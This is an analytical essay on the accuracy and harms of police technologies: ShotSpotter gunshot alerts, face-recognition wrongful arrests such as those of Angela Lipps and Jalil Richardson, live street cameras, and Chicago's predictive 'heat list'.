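Researchers could estimate how many alerts were real by checking how often officers find evidence after shots that a camera recorded. If officers found evidence 60% of the time, the Chicago figure would suggest that only about 15% of alerts were real (or somewhat more, since shots on camera are probably easier to trace). The cause of a false alert can leave evidence too, such as a spent firework. But officers closed 70% of the alerts with a recorded outcome under a code for "other police service", which covers both finding fireworks and finding nothing.

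### The company's 97%

The company claimed "97% aggregate accuracy" in its statement to the Associated Press, a figure that an analytics firm it commissioned had verified. The rate is calculated over real-time detections across all its customers, so it is not an accuracy rate for Chicago or any other single city. If it applied to the alerts published in 2021, nearly 9,000 of them would have been wrong.

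How the company learns of errors matters more than who checked the arithmetic. If the company relies on police to report errors, an officer who finds an empty street has nothing definite to report, so the alert may count as correct. The accuracy rate could then be very high even if many alerts were false.

Brendan Max argues in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) that the company has largely skipped the validation tests and error analysis expected of a forensic method, while prosecutors have used its evidence in over 200 trials. Max is not a neutral observer, because he works for the Cook County Public Defender, whose office fought to obtain the reviewers' manual in the Williams case. But if SoundThinking had a good test of its error rate, it would have strong reason to publish it.

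SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that the audit examined how police used the tool and that it used incomplete data. That is a fair objection to calling 91% of alerts false, but it doesn't help much with the city's decision, because Chicago was paying for what its police could do with the alerts. The Inspector General concluded that the available data did not clearly show the alerts' value to law enforcement.

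### A street's record of alerts

Some officers used ShotSpotter to justify stops when they weren't responding to an alert. The Inspector General searched for mentions of the system in stop reports that didn't match any alert number, and read a sample of 72. In ten, officers cited the area's general history of alerts as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. One of the ten stops led to an arrest.

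In one of these reports, a man crossing the street swore at passing officers and raised his middle finger. They noticed a heavy object in his hoodie pocket and wrote that, because of "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby, they believed it might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. Another officer wrote that the area was "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" and described a pat-down that also found nothing.

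The sample is too small to say how common this was, but it shows that false alerts can keep doing harm after the police have left. An alert that led officers to an empty street still adds to that street's count, and can later make a bulge in someone's pocket look more dangerous to them. One officer wrote of "multiple bonafide" alerts, so at least some officers may try to separate real alerts from false ones. Streets without microphones don't build up such a record, however many shootings they have. Chicago's sensors covered 12 police districts, and Mayor Brandon Johnson has said that the system led to overpolicing in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

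American courts let officers consider whether an area is high in crime when deciding to stop someone, but being in such an area is not enough by itself to justify a stop. A count of unverified alerts is weak evidence of how much crime an area has. In August 2025, Chicago agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who said officers had improperly stopped them on the basis of alerts.

### Fireworks on South Winchester Avenue

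Chicago's police gave ShotSpotter alerts the same priority as gun crimes in progress, and warned officers in written orders that one or more offenders might still be at the scene. The warning is sensible if the alert is right, but it also means officers arrive expecting a gunman.

At about 11:30 p.m. on 25 January 2024, three officers answered an alert near the 8500 block of South Winchester Avenue. In a preliminary account a month later, COPA (2024), the city agency that investigates police shootings, said the officers saw a boy standing near a house. As one of them got out of the car, there was a loud bang, which investigators later determined was fireworks. The officer fired towards the boy and missed. Nobody had shot at the police, and officers recovered no weapon.

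Video shows the boy lighting fireworks as police approached and an officer shouting "shots fired", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). HuffPost reported that the officer who fired went on administrative duty for 30 days.

COPA's statement doesn't identify the sound behind the original alert. The Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago for the time being, dispute continues* (2024) reports that it was likely fireworks too. If so, the reviewer, who heard a recording, and the officer, who was a few metres away, both mistook the same boy's fireworks for gunfire.

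The second bang did little to show whether the officer was facing gunfire or fireworks, though it must have seemed to him to confirm the alert. A boy with fireworks was at least as likely as a gunman to make another bang. Hardly anyone could work this out while getting out of a car at night, so the officers needed to hear before they arrived that the noise might be fireworks.

The reviewer could tell officers she is unsure when she sends the location. "One bang, possibly fireworks" would take a second to read. Officers who see those words every night may stop taking them seriously, and one may eventually walk up to a real gunman. That risk is worth testing in training exercises, but it is a weak reason to tell officers that a doubtful sound is a gunshot.

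### Response times and survival

The main argument for ShotSpotter is that people often don't report gunfire. The Inspector General cites a 2016 Brookings Institution study of Washington, D.C., by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents led to a 911 call about the noise. Carr and Doleac used ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts they counted as shootings would make residents look less likely to report gunfire than they are.

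Detroit police told the city council that they had reached some shootings minutes before anyone called, according to CBS News' *Detroit City Council delays decision on ShotSpotter contract extension*. A deputy chief later described a scene with no occupied houses nearby. Alerts are most valuable in places like that, because there may be nobody to report the shooting. Lakesha Brooks told the council that her seven-year-old son, who had been shot, would have died without ShotSpotter, according to WXYZ's *City council approves extending ShotSpotter contract in Detroit through March 2027*.

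A quick alert doesn't guarantee a quick response. In May 2023, ShotSpotter correctly detected more than half a dozen shots in Chicago's Avalon Park on a busy night. Officers took over half an hour to arrive, the Chicago Tribune reports, and found Areanah Preston, an off-duty officer, fatally shot on her lawn. An extra minute of review matters little compared with a delay that long. Chicago also never used the system to dispatch paramedics, so a victim's treatment still depended on someone calling for help.

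The wider studies are discouraging. A 2020 study of St. Louis, cited by the Inspector General, found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the sensors were installed, with no significant reduction in crime. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, although a county-wide average could hide a benefit in the few neighbourhoods with sensors. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2022), a campaign group, cites research that found no significant effect on victims' medical outcomes. This doesn't rule out Brooks's account of her son, because a system can save a few people without detectably changing the average.

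Chicago turned off its microphones in September 2024, despite warnings that violence would surge. Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, found that homicides in the areas the microphones had covered then fell by about 32% over the first nine months or so of 2025. The predicted surge didn't happen, but fatal shootings across the whole city fell by nearly 33% that year, which is a reason not to credit the shutdown with the drop. Detroit's police point to a 40% drop in gunshot alerts where they have sensors, but it would likewise be a mistake to credit the sensors on that basis alone.

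### Who has kept it

Chicago may bring gunshot detection back. In November 2026, more than 72% of voters supported a non-binding referendum on restarting it, and two weeks later the city council voted 43–7 to demand a contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Mayor Brandon Johnson intends to run a free pilot first.

Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to keep ShotSpotter until March 2027 while police test alternatives. New York still uses it. The council in Sparks, Nevada, voted unanimously to renew its contract until 2029, after a resident objected that the police chief's statistics left out false alarms (Shaw, 2026, *Sparks City Council Renews SoundThinking Inc. Contract*). In October 2026, the council in Springfield, Illinois, was considering a three-year renewal (Gardner Lara, 2026, *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter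 renewal*).

Chicago wants any replacement to report incidents within 60 seconds and with 95% accuracy. To measure accuracy, the city will have to decide how to count an alert that leads officers to an empty street.

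## Face recognition: arrests from database searches and stops from street cameras

Officers who respond to a gunshot alert usually leave if they find nothing at the location, but a face match gives them a name, and they may arrest that person weeks later and a thousand miles away.

Police use face recognition for two different tasks. In a database search, an investigator has a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera, and software returns the most similar faces from a large collection of photographs. A live camera compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. When a live camera produces an alert, an officer can ask the person for a passport, which often shows whether the alert was right. The same check doesn't help after a database search, because the police already know whom the software picked out. If detectives arrest a woman because software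 matched her to a picture of a bank thief, her driving licence will confirm only that she is the woman they meant to arrest. They need to find out where she was on the day of the theft.

### The closest face in the database

British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million mugshots, according to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Good software will usually rank the culprit's mugshot near the top if it is in the collection. Otherwise, the most similar face will belong to somebody who looks like the culprit but didn't commit the crime.

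Suppose a still is so blurred that one stranger in a million would match it as well as the culprit does. A database of 19 million mugshots would include about 19 such strangers, so even if the culprit is in it, he is only one of about 20 good candidates. Software does much better with clear photographs. Even then, a larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes, including some who resemble him more closely.

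A high threshold can make the software return nobody, which is the right answer when the culprit isn't in the database. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that British forces wanted more candidates and lobbied to search the national database at lower settings, although they knew that bias increased there. Research for the Home Office found that, at certain settings, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. The forces argued that this posed little risk because a human operator would make the final decision about an arrest.

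As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face recognition searches, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police and crime commissioners in England and Wales attributed the lack of known harm to luck. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury two months later.

### A photograph on a forged card

In the United States, Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail after police ran a face-recognition search on the wrong picture. In April and May 2025, another woman with forged identity cards stole from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures taken from the internet. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks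 $10 million*, the software suggested a social-media photograph of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. They gave the lead to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched surveillance pictures of the thief. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, pointed out that the photograph on a forged card might not show the person carrying it.

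It is unclear whether the forger copied Lipps's own picture from social media. If so, the software matched it correctly, and Lipps was another victim of the fraud. Better software would not prevent this kind of mistake, and might make it worse by returning the wrong woman with more confidence.

The Fargo detective checked the match himself, comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social-media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* adds that he reportedly wrote that she appeared to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps's lawsuit disputes this, saying that her face and build were different from the thief's and that she has a neck tattoo while the woman in the footage does not. If the footage shows the neck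 clearly, the tattoo should have counted for more than all the similarities together, because face-search software selects people who look similar.

Lipps's bank records could have cleared her, because they showed her making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. A judge signed the arrest warrant on 1 July, and police in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July. Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) gives the police department's timeline for what followed. Lipps reached the county jail in Fargo on 30 October. The detective heard about her alibi on 12 December, 151 days after her arrest, and first interviewed her on 19 December. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, 11 days after her lawyer produced the evidence.

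Fargo's police say they didn't know until 5 December that she was in the local jail. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that her lawyers told CNN they have seen a 14 July email notifying several North Dakota law enforcement personnel of her arrest. Part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations, so the face recognition match may not account for all of it.

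The detectives had weeks between the thefts and the warrant, so haste explains very little here. People who investigate bank fraud also know how to ask for bank records. West Fargo's detectives had the same match and did not seek charges, so the two departments seem to have differed mainly in what they thought a match entitled them to do. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* quotes West Fargo's police chief, Pete Nielsen, calling the technology "just a tool" and saying it was the other agency's job to decide about charges. That is reasonable but incomplete. If West Fargo had written on the lead that it had searched only the photograph on the card, Fargo's detectives would have been very unlikely to make their mistake.

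Fargo has since changed its rules. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* describes a directive that requires a commander to approve each search and allows only state or federal centres to run it. Officers also check the jail's booking list every day for names from their cases, which should shorten the wait for an interview. A well-run search of the right picture can still return a lookalike, and none of the reported changes requires a detective to check where that person was at the time of the crime before asking for a warrant.

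Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026. The city declined to comment. Her lawyer said that nobody has formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The prosecutors dropped the charges but can file them again.

### An "85% match" and two witnesses

The evidence against Jalil Richardson appears stronger, because two witnesses identified him. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned that it was stolen when he tried to register it. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which suggested Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer and his brother then each picked Richardson from a photographic line-up.

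Prosecutors said the 85% match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the standard for an arrest in the United States, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. A judge agreed. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville.

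The 85% score, like the London threshold of 0.64, measures how similar two pictures are, not the chance that Richardson sold the car. An officer may have taken it for something closer to that chance. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, Richardson's wife recalls the officer saying that her husband had come back "as close as 85%" and that this was why he had charged her husband. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but its explanation calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which would confuse most people. In an earlier Jacksonville case, the software rated Robert Dillon a 93% match to a man who had tried to lure a child. Dillon lived 300 miles away, and prosecutors dropped that case too.

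The witnesses' evidence may be less independent of the software's score than it seems. Each witness had spent about half an hour with the seller and had seen far more of him than the camera recorded. But the software had selected Richardson because he looked like the seller, and remembering the seller's face well may lead a witness to pick a close lookalike.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspect has a 20% chance of being the culprit before any line-up, and that a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 70% of the time. If the police found the suspect through, for example, a phone number, a witness might pick him 10% of the time if he were innocent. Two witnesses who both chose him would then raise the chance of guilt from 20% to about 92%. But if face recognition software selected him for his resemblance to the culprit, a witness might pick him 50% of the time if he were innocent.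 The same two identifications would then raise the chance of guilt to only about 33%, so about two in three men arrested on this basis would be innocent.

The other faces in the line-up can make this worse. In its lawsuit for Dillon, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that police choose the fillers, the people known to be innocent, for their resemblance to the suspect rather than to the culprit. The suspect may then be the only person in the line-up whom software has selected for looking like the culprit. Richardson says that the other men in his line-up looked nothing like him, which would have made him stand out even more. Police could choose fillers from the search's other high-ranking candidates, provided they know those men to be innocent. Witnesses would probably identify fewer culprits from such a line-up, but an identification would be stronger evidence of guilt.

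Richardson's time sheets could have cleared him, because they showed that he was at work in Charlotte when the seller met the buyer in Jacksonville. He says nobody contacted him before the warrant. His lawyer later showed police the time sheets, but they and the prosecutors "were not satisfied", according to Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026), which cites a Charlotte television station. Some suspicion of a time sheet is fair, since a colleague can clock in for an absent friend, but a call to his supervisor or a request for his phone's location records could have helped resolve it. Prosecutors accepted the alibi and dropped the case more than a year after the sale. By then, Richardson says, he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

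### The officers' "own visual assessment"

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He says he had never visited the town. A search of the national database had matched him with footage of the burglar. His mugshot was there because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

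He offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they handcuffed him anyway. The officers were from Hampshire's police and were arresting him for Thames Valley Police, whose detectives arrived to interview him many hours later. He went home at about 2 a.m., after nearly ten hours in custody.

Choudhury's alibi turned out to matter less than his appearance. He describes the burglar as a clean-shaven youth of about 18 with lighter skin and a bigger nose, whereas Choudhury has a beard. He says the interviewing officers told him they knew he wasn't the suspect "after looking at footage of the suspect and looking at my picture". If "my picture" was the old mugshot, these officers compared the same two images as the colleague who had approved the arrest and reached the opposite conclusion within minutes. Having already met him must have made this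 easier for them. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, adds that the mugshot was more than four years old at the time of the burglary. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor, but the photograph's age is easy to check, and an officer who noticed it would have had a good reason to find a recent one.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress and denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said that officers had based it on their "own visual assessment" after the match. It also told Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. Both statements could be true. The software may have matched him because it makes more mistakes with Asian faces, and an officer may then have compared the two pictures and agreed. In that case, the officer's assessment did not protect against the software's bias, even though forces had relied on such assessments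 when they argued for the lower settings.

Wilding reports that South Wales police paid damages to a Black man they had wrongly arrested over stalking offences after he appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches. The reviewer who chose him was not simply accepting the software's first answer. They may have read down the list until a face looked right, which will probably happen with a list that long.

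### How well people match faces

People can recognise their friends even in terrible photographs, but they are worse at recognising strangers than they tend to assume. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people match strangers' faces in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a face with a list of similar faces that the software had selected from passport photographs, and decided whether any of them showed the same person. They were wrong more than half the time when the faces were of adults.

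Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, probably because an officer who approves the wrong face rarely finds out and so learns little from practice. Specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points, which is a good reason to send matches to them, though even they made many errors. A detective who handles an occasional match between other cases probably performs more like the passport officers.

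In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how likely it was that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some of them first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had already judged the pair to be the same or different. Their ratings shifted towards the earlier verdict, and did so about as much when it was said to come from a computer as when it was said to come from a person.

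The volunteers were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching pairs with the labels as without them. What changed was the amount of similarity they required before calling a pair a match. On this account, a detective who checks a match may notice the burglar's bigger nose as readily as anyone else and then be more willing to explain it away. Extra time would not help much with that. A better remedy is to have an officer compare the still with several mugshots without knowing which one the software preferred. (European rules will require two people to verify certain biometric matches, but two people who both know the machine's answer may lean the same way.)

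The volunteers could not send anyone to jail, so real officers may be more careful. But officers are also under pressure to solve the case, which would tend to make them less careful.

### Two people called the fourteenth

The number of known wrongful arrests in the United States depends on the date of the count. An older ACLU page lists at least seven. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler call Kimberlee Williams the fourteenth. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail on a Maryland warrant for bank fraud, though her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. Two months after the ACLU publicised her case, Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described Richardson as at least the fourteenth.

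Police arrested Williams in 2021, years before Richardson, but her case became widely known only in April 2026. Schwartz was citing the ACLU's list, probably a version that did not yet include her. By 10 June the ACLU had counted 15 people, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), and Reason says this total includes Dillon and Richardson. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, gave the latest figure, at least 16, in September 2026. Her figure appears in *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a Fox News report.

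The list of sixteen cases in about seven years is almost certainly incomplete, so the small number is not evidence of a good record. Williams's case took about five years to reach the list, and there is no reason to think hers was the last. Choudhury learned of the face match only after he complained, and two British solicitors have told Wilding they are working on other such claims. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says some American police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of the technology. A suspect who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or who never learns how the police found him, would not appear in any count.

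The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police have run or how many arrests followed. The counted cases are better evidence of how the mistakes happen. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that the problem involves both the technology and people in the overwhelming majority of cases. Lipps's and Richardson's cases support his claim.

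### Detroit's rule on warrants

Nearly everyone involved in these arrests already agreed that a match is only a lead. British police chiefs tell forces to treat matches as intelligence, not fact. Jacksonville's sheriff, T. K. Waters, said in 2025 that if a detective offered him a match as probable cause, he would probably throw the detective out of his office. Lipps says in her lawsuit that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota both prohibit officers from relying on face recognition alone, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

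A detective can easily satisfy such a rule without learning anything new, by comparing the two pictures himself or showing the lookalike to a witness. The match is then no longer the only evidence in the file, but the added evidence depends on the same resemblance.

Detroit's rule is stricter. Its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit changed their procedures. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, sets out the main terms. Detectives may not build a line-up from a match alone, or seek a warrant based only on a match and the line-up identification that came from it. They must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review the warrant request.

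Under these rules, a detective could not have sought Richardson's warrant on the evidence the prosecutors named. Lipps's warrant would probably have failed too, unless a supervisor accepted the detective's own comparison as independent. The article proposes a useful test, which is to remove the suggested name from the file and ask what still connects the person with the crime. On the public evidence, only resemblance connected Lipps and Richardson to the crimes, and the same seems to be true of Choudhury.

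The rule will let some culprits go free when the face is the only clue, which is a serious loss after a rape or a murder. Detectives can still investigate the name, though, and most guilty people leave other evidence, such as a phone near the scene or the stolen money. If a suspect is about to hurt somebody, a force may decide it can't wait for such evidence, but there was no such emergency in a months-old bank fraud.

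There is little evidence of the settlement's effect. Neither of the 2025 American cases above came from Detroit, but the same is true of most American cities. Known wrongful arrests are so rare that judging the rules by them would take a long time. It would be more informative to know how many warrant requests Detroit's supervisors have sent back, and whether the extra evidence then pointed to the same person.

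Schwartz thinks the technology is "simply too dangerous for law enforcement to be using at all". The many rules that failed to prevent these arrests lend his view some support. But West Fargo's detectives used the same match and jailed nobody, so restrained use is at least possible. It is less clear whether most departments would show that restraint without a court settlement.

### Cameras in the street

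Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of named people, which is usually much smaller than the databases searched to identify a suspect. A watchlist of several thousand people contains far fewer lookalikes for any given passer-by than a database of 19 million. Starting with a known name also helps, because the officer can question the person on the spot.

Even so, early results were poor. The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019 and invited two University of Essex researchers, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, to observe. Fussey and Murray concluded that it was "highly possible" that a court would find the force's use of the technology unlawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that another force, South Wales Police, had breached privacy, data protection and equality laws in its use of the technology. One local outlet reported that seven in eight of the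 Metropolitan Police's alerts that year were false.

The software has since improved a great deal. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 alerts and classed ten as false, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*. None of the ten led to an arrest. Most of the force's deployments in 2026 had no false alerts.

Western Australia's police began a face recognition trial in 2026 and published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is eight false alerts divided by more than 905,000 scanned faces. Those eight were 3.8% of the 209 alerts.

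| | London, year to September 2025 | Western Australia, 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | over 905,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 209 |
| False alerts | 10 | 8 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0009% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Faces scanned for each alert | about 1,500 | about 4,300 |

The Australian system made about three times as many errors per face as London's, but its alerts were about eight times as likely to be wrong. The rest of the difference comes from the crowd and the watchlist. Cameras in Western Australia scanned nearly three times as many faces for every alert, so they produced fewer correct alerts relative to false ones.

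An alert that is wrong one time in 26 is still a good enough basis for approaching someone and asking a polite question, but not for handcuffing them. Western Australia's written policy says that a live alert alone gives no grounds for an arrest or any other use of police powers. Officers must confirm the match before they step in.

Both forces decide for themselves which alerts were false. This is easy when an officer has seen the person's identification. If the person disappears into a station before an officer reaches them, the force can only guess from the pictures, and it could count a lookalike as a correct match. The published rates would be more useful if forces gave separate figures for the alerts they had confirmed in person.

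### What the police say they gain

The Home Office says live cameras helped in cases associated with 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, calls the technology "game-changing", and the policing minister, Sarah Jones, has compared it with DNA matching. If most of those 962 people would otherwise have remained at large, the benefit is considerable and the harm from false stops was small by comparison. But police would have found some of them simply by visiting their homes.

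Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on face recognition for Britain's police chiefs, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods takes 53.9% more officer hours than one made with face recognition. Wilding asked how the force had worked this out and learned that the figure excludes the cost of the technology and doesn't account for the type of offence. The second omission may matter more, because his own analysis suggests that theft is the most common offence for which the cameras identify suspects, and hunting a murderer takes far more hours than arresting a shoplifter.

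The results also vary by place. Thames Valley Police scanned around 100,000 faces in the first months of its deployments and made six arrests, or one for every 17,000 faces. The rate in London was roughly one for every 3,000. In Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police have mounted cameras permanently, the force reports a 12% fall in some crimes. But Wilding found that crime rose in one of the areas right beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. The cameras may have moved some crime a few streets away, or the changes may be unrelated to them.

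Police defend database searches on the grounds that they produce leads investigators would not otherwise have. In Fargo, a tip-off or witness was unlikely to name a stranger who had withdrawn money with a forged card. When the police there finally sent the surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence centre, it gave them several new potential suspects. One of them may be the thief, but they all look like her, so each needs the alibi check that Lipps didn't get.

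### Shaun Thompson's challenge

A live camera falsely flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who campaigns against knife crime. Officers stopped him, questioned him for more than 20 minutes (Thompson says 30) and made him show identification. This was far less harmful than six months in jail, but a bank card and a careful look at his face might have established his identity in two or three minutes.

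He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. Their lawyer, Dan Squires, argued that the force's rules put no meaningful limit on where it may use the cameras, because the permitted locations include most of London's public spaces. He mostly left accuracy aside. The force's lawyer, Anya Proops, called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem", which is true relative to three million faces. The judges reserved their decision and had not given it when Wilding described the hearing that April.

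## People and journeys flagged before any offence: Chicago, Pasco County and US roads

Angela Lipps's bank records and Jalil Richardson's time sheets could clear them because each crime had happened on a particular day in a particular place. A man whom police expect to take part in a shooting next year can't offer an alibi. He can only deny having such plans, as would someone who had them. A reviewer can therefore check only the information behind the forecast.

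Police contact can also change whether a listed person is later involved in a shooting. Suppose police visit 400 people, 40 of whom would have been involved in a shooting if left alone. If the visits prevent half of those cases, the prediction will come true for 20 people, or 5%. If the visits instead draw another 20 people into shootings, it will come true for 60, or 15%. An official who judged the list by how often its predictions came true would therefore rate it higher when the visits did harm than when they helped. To find out what effect the visits had, police would have to leave some listed people alone, ideally chosen at random, and compare them with the people they visited.

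### Who Chicago put on its list

In March 2013 Chicago's police department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered at very high risk of gun violence. Officers called it the heat list. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and its first version used only two numbers. One was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of links one step further away, where the subject had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model covered five years, gave recent arrests more weight, and raised the estimated risk more steeply as the number of links grew. For some people with many links, it put the odds of being killed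 at thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues thought such figures reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger, and the developers capped the score at "500+".

*Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence* (Gorner) reports that police described a longer set of factors to the Chicago Tribune that summer, including criminal records, parole status and weapons arrests. The department's reviewers may have considered these factors when they vetted the model's output. A central unit was supposed to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or more, but it also used its own intelligence and left some of the highest scorers off.

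This first model estimated only a person's chance of being killed, but the police warned the people on the list as though they might also kill someone.

The reviewers also seem to have missed some easy checks. A Tribune reporter who visited some of the listed addresses in the Austin neighbourhood found that several people lived elsewhere or were in custody. One was serving two consecutive four-year sentences for selling heroin, so a check of the prison register would have shown that he was unlikely to be shot in Chicago that year.

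### What RAND found

Chicago's police were unwilling to assign people to the list at random. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared the 426 people on the list with unlisted people who had similar links to homicide victims, giving the most weight to those with similar scores, ages and arrest records. They followed both groups for a year.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people, compared with similar unlisted people |
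|---|---|
| Killed | No significant difference |
| Shot | No significant difference |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times as likely |
| Arrested for anything | No significant difference |
| Recorded in at least one police "contact card" | About 1.5 times as likely |

The list didn't measurably protect anyone. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after it came out, but the decline had already started. The researchers found an even larger fall when they assumed the list had come out in any of the six months before its actual release.

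The study supports a narrower claim than the common summary that the list led to arrests. Morris (2016), in *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago*, wrote that the list served only to help police target the people on it after a crime. In the study, listed people were not significantly more likely to be arrested in general, and the difference in shooting arrests rests on nine listed people against five in the matched group. The published standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five outcomes related to violence, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

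If the difference is real, the police offered a believable explanation for it. They told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. Detectives who do this will catch a larger share of the guilty people on the list than of those not on it, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have helped to solve some shootings. But the same habit can make a list look more accurate than it is. The model's developers claimed in 2015 that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure counts arrests, it may include people who were caught because detectives started with the list.

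The other possibility is that the attention drove listed people to violence. The researchers found no convincing sign of this, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because four of the nine arrest records had no date for the shooting.

Even without any such effects, the list was wrong about most of the people on it in the sense that would matter to them. That year, 29 of the 426 were shot or arrested for a shooting, and the other 397, or 93%, were neither. Three people on the list were killed, a far higher rate than among residents without a criminal record. But those deaths were fewer than 1% of the city's 405 homicides, so preventing all three would hardly have changed the city's total.

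It is hard to say what a better-run programme would have achieved. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings did not mention the list. Most districts just had officers contact the people on it more often. The Chicago Police Department's reply, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), stressed that the study covered only the "first phase" of the project, which had reached version five by then.

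### A visit to Robert McDaniel

In July 2013 Barbara West, the police commander for the Austin district, visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction. Gorner thought McDaniel was probably on the list because a childhood friend, once arrested with him over marijuana, had been shot dead the year before.

By Gorner's account, the visit was cordial. West warned McDaniel that he would face consequences if he committed any more crimes. A criminal justice specialist who came with her offered him social services, and he considered accepting them. Two officers waited on the porch. McDaniel told the newspaper that the neighbours had noticed and that he was afraid they would take him for a police informer.

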